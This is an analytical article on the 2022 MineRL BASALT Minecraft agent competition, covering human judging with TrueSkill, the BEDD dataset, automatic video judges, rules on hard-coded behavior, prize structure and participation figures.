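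The agents probably improved, since VPT let all of them move around competently. To measure the improvement, the organizers could have shown judges videos from both years side by side.

### What the overall verdict hides

The detailed questions give a better idea of what each agent could do. BEDD contains 27,905 answers, including the overall verdicts, with between seven and eleven for each pair of videos.

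GoUp's waterfall score of 1.21 was by far the highest of any team. According to the BEDD paper, its agent created waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but it did poorly on everything else, including the location and the picture. It probably won because most of its opponents made no waterfall.

In their detailed answers about the cave task, judges thought GoUp's agent searched reasonably well and went to places likely to have caves, but it often failed to find one. The organizers suspect its cave detector was at fault, and the team could improve that without changing how the agent explores.

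The questions can also be used to check the judges. The random agent should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village, since an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages anything. A good score for avoiding harm is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the agent also built something.

### Adding a new agent

BEDD includes the videos, the verdicts and the software for collecting more, so researchers can add an agent without repeating the whole competition. They run the new agent in the same test worlds, which they must not use for training, and have people compare its videos with the existing ones. The agent may use only the screen image, and the researchers may not modify the game.

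TrueSkill suits this because a new agent's estimate moves quickly while established agents' estimates stay almost fixed. If a new agent rated 25 beats an established agent with the same rating but an uncertainty of only 0.7, the new agent gains 5.4 points and the established one loses 0.04.

Microsoft Research estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 two-player matches to rate a player, and up to three times as many in practice. In the competition, each agent was in about 90 comparisons per task on average. Giving one new agent as many comparisons across the four tasks would take about 360 judgments and cost about 1,750 dollars at the 2022 rate, roughly an eighth of the original bill.

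The new verdicts would still come from different judges, who may have different standards or be quicker to call a draw. Adding an agent also changes the average and standard deviation on each task, so researchers have to recalculate every agent's normalized scores before comparing them.

### Automatic judges

Milani and colleagues also released the judgments to help researchers build automatic judges. They want researchers to use these judges for quick checks during development and still have people do the final evaluation.

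The closest attempt so far is *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft benchmark that now has 3,452 basic tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can take images as input, first writes scoring criteria for a task, such as progress, use of materials and recognition of mistakes. It then scores an agent from sampled video frames. The researchers report 91.5 percent alignment with human ratings. On a set of 30 samples, the automatic judge was 8.1 times more cost-effective than human labeling and 4.8 times more efficient. Scoring worked less well without written criteria.

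Results on other games are also encouraging. In *PlaySuite* (2026), six people and several models rated progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. Two people's ratings were within one level of each other 93 percent of the time. Qwen3.5-9B's ratings were within one level of a person's 90 percent of the time, compared with 77 and 81 percent for two other models. Being within one level on a five-level scale is a loose standard, though, and BASALT judges often have to choose between two agents at nearly the same level.

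Choosing between two attempts is harder. *BrowserArena* (2025) had models compare two web-browsing agents and pick one or call a tie, much as BASALT's judges do. GPT-4o matched the human answer in 68 percent of 25 cases when given both a written record of the agents' actions and animated images of their screens, but in only 48 percent when given the images alone. The images-only test is closer to BASALT, where a judge has only the video. For comparison, always answering "draw" would match 37 percent of the verdicts in BEDD.

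Newer models still make many mistakes on individual pairs of videos, but these can largely cancel out over a long evaluation. In *VibeVideoBench* (2026), panels of automatic judges scored videos that AI agents had made by writing code. The panels agreed with people on 70 to 73 percent of the pairs where both had a preference. But over 239 tasks, their rankings of nine systems had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.98 with the human ranking, where 1 would be an identical order. The panels also gave ordinary scores to videos that people had marked as bad.

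An automatic judge of this quality might therefore reproduce the BASALT leaderboard but provide poor rewards for training, because training depends on the score for each video. None of these four projects tested its judges on the BASALT recordings. BEDD would allow a direct test, since it includes the human verdict and a written reason for every pair.

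## Steering entrants towards the intended research

The organizers wanted research on fine-tuning from human feedback and put that aim in the competition's name. But the ranking depended only on which agents the judges preferred, not on how they worked. In NeurIPS's *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, the organizers told entrants that they could use any method but that they expected teams to fine-tune the models provided. AIcrowd's rules explicitly allowed hard-coded behavior, such as fixed rules for moving the player, and GoUp won with such scripts.

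In their 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues hoped that scoring every team on four different tasks would encourage general methods over hard-coding. This didn't stop GoUp from hard-coding, because the four tasks followed much the same pattern.

### Strict rules or open rules

The organizers could have banned hand-written behavior, as they did in an earlier contest, MineRL Diamond. Agents in that contest had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, and a program gave them points for each item they collected on the way. Its rules, set out in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021), required teams to train a model "without relying on human domain knowledge".

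It was hard to say exactly what this ruled out. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021) give some examples in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. A team could reward its agent for curiosity, but not for coming across a particular object. The agent could learn when to switch between skills, but the team could not hard-code the conditions for switching.

Enforcing such rules took a lot of work. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that entrants asked many questions about the rules, often the same ones in different places. A committee then spent more hours than planned searching code for hand-written behavior.

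For 2020, the Diamond organizers made most hard-coding impossible. They trained a neural network to turn the agent's actions and inventory into lists of 64 numbers that people couldn't interpret. A team could no longer write "if you have planks, make a table", because it didn't know which numbers stood for planks or for making a table. Guss and colleagues report that this completely stopped teams from designing actions by hand. Even so, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) mentions in a footnote that the organizers later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules. The BASALT organizers could not easily have scrambled the controls in 2022, because VPT produces ordinary key presses and mouse movements.

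Strict rules also led to weaker agents. In 2021, Diamond had a strict research track and an open track in which teams could use any technique. A team called X3 won the research track with 77 points and came second in the open track with 442, using hand-written behavior for everything except chopping trees. The winner of the open track obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 attempts, while nobody in the research track obtained one.

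Hard-coding explains only part of the gap, because the open track also had no limit on training. Its winner used 2.5 billion frames of play, while the research track allowed only 8 million. But Kanervisto and colleagues point out that a programmer can handle crafting with a single if-then statement, whereas an agent has trouble learning a step it needs only once per attempt. Chopping trees was easier to learn than to program, since the agent first has to find a tree and walk to it.

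BASALT's open rules avoided the need for policing. Shah and colleagues report that entrants in 2021 asked very few questions about the rules, and that any way of solving the tasks would have counted as progress. But under open rules, a team can win without doing the intended research. In 2022, the organizers tried to make up for this with separate research prizes, which Milani and colleagues describe as a balance that future organizers can adjust.

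### KAIROS changes its approach

KAIROS entered in both years and tried both ways of competing. In 2021 it won with a state machine that combined learned and hand-written parts. An image classifier, trained on about 82,000 labeled images, sorted what was on the screen into twelve classes, such as caves, mountains and animals. A second module estimated the agent's position from its past actions and Minecraft's walking speed of about 4.3 meters a second. The agent learned to get around by imitating the demonstrations, from which the team had removed everything except movement. The team scripted most of the rest. In the cave task, for example, once the classifier detected a cave with high confidence, a script threw the snowball that ended the attempt.

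Judges compared videos in the usual way and gave the same agent a prize for the most human-like behavior. A partly scripted agent can therefore look more human than agents trained only to imitate people.

In 2022, the KAIROS team followed the organizers' stated aim and trained its agent on people's preferences, using the PIQL algorithm. It came ninth of the eleven teams on the leaderboard, slightly below the baseline, but won a research prize. Milani and colleagues cite the team as an example of how a competition's ranking can conflict with its purpose.

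The KAIROS case is a good illustration, since a team that cared only about its rank would have done better to keep writing scripts, as GoUp did. But it is poor evidence that preference learning works worse than hand-coding. KAIROS changed almost everything at once, the controls had become harder, and its scores in the two years can't be compared because it faced different opponents. A single new algorithm, with no reported test of what the preferences added, also provides little evidence about preference learning in general.

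Nor did hand-coding always win by much. The runner-up in 2021, obsidian, learned purely from demonstrations and finished only 0.06 behind KAIROS.

### What the prizes rewarded

AIcrowd advertised $20,000 in ordinary prizes, plus $100,000 for an exceptional result.

| Prize | Amount | Basis | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | $7,000 | Judges' ranking | GoUp |
| Second place | $4,000 | Judges' ranking | UniTeam |
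| Third place | $3,000 | Judges' ranking | voggite |
| Research | Five awards of $1,000 | One advisor's choice each | UniTeam (two), KABasalt (two), KAIROS (one) |
| Community support | $1,000 in total | Helping other entrants | Several participants |
| Blue Sky award | $100,000 | Human-level performance on at least three tasks | None reported |

The prizes still rewarded rank more than research. GoUp's first prize was larger than all five research awards together, and KAIROS's research award was a third of voggite's third-place prize. UniTeam did well in both. Bielefeld University's *Bielefeld neuroinformatics researchers take second place in Minecraft-based AI agent competition* (2023) confirms that the team received $2,000 for research on top of its $4,000 for second place.

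Each advisor read a description of the teams' methods, watched a video of the agents, and could also look at the scores. Milani and colleagues report that the advisors generally preferred elegant and ambitious approaches, even when the results were poor. Three of the five awards went to teams working on preference learning, so the awards supported the intended research, but they rewarded promising ideas more than findings. KABasalt won two awards, although most of what it had working was code connecting VPT to existing libraries.

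The original announcement had suggested prizes for more demanding results: new negative results, such as evidence that human corrections don't help, and measurements of how performance depends on the amount of human data. If the advisors had required such a result, KAIROS would have had a reason to test its agent with and without preferences.

The Blue Sky award also depended on performance alone. An agent counted as human-level on a task if the judges preferred its attempts to human demonstrations at least 50 percent of the time. Any agents that reached this level on three of the four tasks would have shared the money equally.

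The retrospective doesn't mention the award, but the scores suggest that nobody came close to winning it. GoUp's waterfall score, the closest any team came, was well below those of both human players. An agent rated below a human should lose to that human more often than it wins, and draws would further reduce its share of wins. The two humans were experts, so the contractors' demonstrations may have been a little easier to beat. However, Milani and colleagues state in the BEDD paper that no agent had matched human performance in either year.

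### Following the advice from 2021

Shah and colleagues ended their 2021 report with three recommendations: allow at least three months for evaluation, make the public leaderboard accurate or remove it, and make it easier to take part. The 2022 organizers acted on all three, with mixed results.

In 2021 the organizers finished judging only about a week before the competition's workshop at NeurIPS, and they advised leaving three months between the deadline and the workshop. In 2022 they left one month. AIcrowd's *Select Submission For Final Evaluation* gave teams until November 6 to choose their final entries and announced the workshop for December 6–8. NeurIPS (2022) lists a three-hour online session for BASALT on December 6. The organizers presented only preliminary results there, according to NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* (2022).

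Judging continued into January 2023, and the organizers announced the winners in March. The judges got roughly the three months recommended in the 2021 report, but only because the organizers let judging run past the workshop. Teams therefore had to present their methods there without knowing the final ranking.

The public leaderboard shows entrants roughly where they stand while they can still improve their agents. In 2021 it relied on too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different. For 2022, the organizers graded the entries themselves. They watched a single recording and scored it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no better than random play, 2 meant as good as the baseline and 5 meant human level. A team's provisional score was its average over the four tasks and did not count towards the final result.

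This was quick, and a team could see roughly how far it was from human play, which a ranking wouldn't show. But the result of a single recording depends heavily on luck. If one agent finds a cave in 40 percent of its attempts and another in 25 percent, then with one recording of each, there is a 30 percent chance that only the better agent succeeds and a 15 percent chance that only the worse one does. The other 55 percent of the time, both succeed or both fail. Under the rules, teams could expect only a rough ordering, and the retrospective doesn't compare it with the final one.

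### Who the easier entry brought in

To make entry easier, the organizers supplied the VPT baseline and added an introductory track. Agents in this track had to obtain a diamond and craft a shovel from it. They earned a reward for each new stage they reached, with 2,048 points for the shovel. Teams submitted a trained agent without its training code, and the score was the agent's best result in 20 attempts.

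The track was meant to teach people to use the software, so the organizers made it easy. One of the VPT models already obtained a diamond in 20 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, it has about a 99 percent chance ($1 - 0.8^{20}$) of getting at least one diamond in 20 attempts. A newcomer could therefore submit an existing model and very likely obtain a diamond.

But the shovel task has a reward function, so the track gave newcomers no practice with the hardest part of BASALT, which is working without one. Shah and colleagues had suspected that people stayed away in 2021 partly because, without a reward function, they could not easily tell whether a change had improved their agent.

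Participation rose in 2022, but the number of teams that reached the final leaderboard hardly changed.

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| People | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Teams on the final leaderboard | 10 | 11 |

These figures come from the retrospective, although the 2021 report put that year's participants at only about 300. Milani and colleagues attribute part of the rise in submissions to the introductory track and think the growth came mostly from less experienced teams. The last row supports that view. The rules allowed for up to 50 teams in the first round of judging, but even BEDD covers only 13. An easy first task can attract people, but these figures don't show that many of them went on to build competitive agents for the four main tasks.

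### Offering several baselines

For future competitions, Milani and colleagues recommend providing a varied set of baselines, to show entrants what kinds of research the organizers have in mind and give them working code to start from. The 2021 report had already recommended more baselines, partly to make the entries more varied, but in 2022 the organizers again provided only behavioral cloning, this time built on VPT.

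Baselines probably influence what teams do. In 2021, all but about five BASALT teams modified or extended the example code. Many entrants in the 2019 Diamond contest called the baselines crucial, and one team won a research prize with a modified version of one. KABasalt's experience in 2022 is perhaps the best evidence. If the organizers had supplied a working example of preference learning with VPT, the team could have spent its time training agents instead of making the libraries compatible.

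How much the baselines differ matters more than how many there are. All four baselines in the 2020 Diamond contest simplified the agent's actions with k-means clustering, which groups similar actions so that the agent only has to choose a group. At least four of the top nine teams did much the same. They may have copied the baselines, but the scrambled controls also gave them a reason to use clustering. One team found that training directly on the scrambled actions didn't work.

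Diamond 2021 came closer to what the retrospective recommends. Its open track had one baseline that followed a fixed sequence of actions and two that combined hand-written behavior with learning. The research track's baselines were behavioral cloning and four reinforcement-learning methods. Entrants in each track could start from code that suited that track's rules.

By December 2023, when the BEDD paper counted two BASALT competitions, the organizers had not run a third in which to try their own advice. The code they released with that paper includes one example of training an agent, which again uses behavioral cloning on top of VPT. AIcrowd's *New Multitask Hierarchical Baseline for RL Task and additional $1,500 prizes* announced a new baseline for IGLU 2022, a similar contest in which agents build structures from written instructions. IGLU 2022 ran in the same year as BASALT 2022, so the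 baseline was not a response to the retrospective. It used a language model to work out which blocks to place, a hand-written program to put them in order, and reinforcement learning to place each one. In BASALT, an example like that would probably have encouraged more entries like GoUp's.
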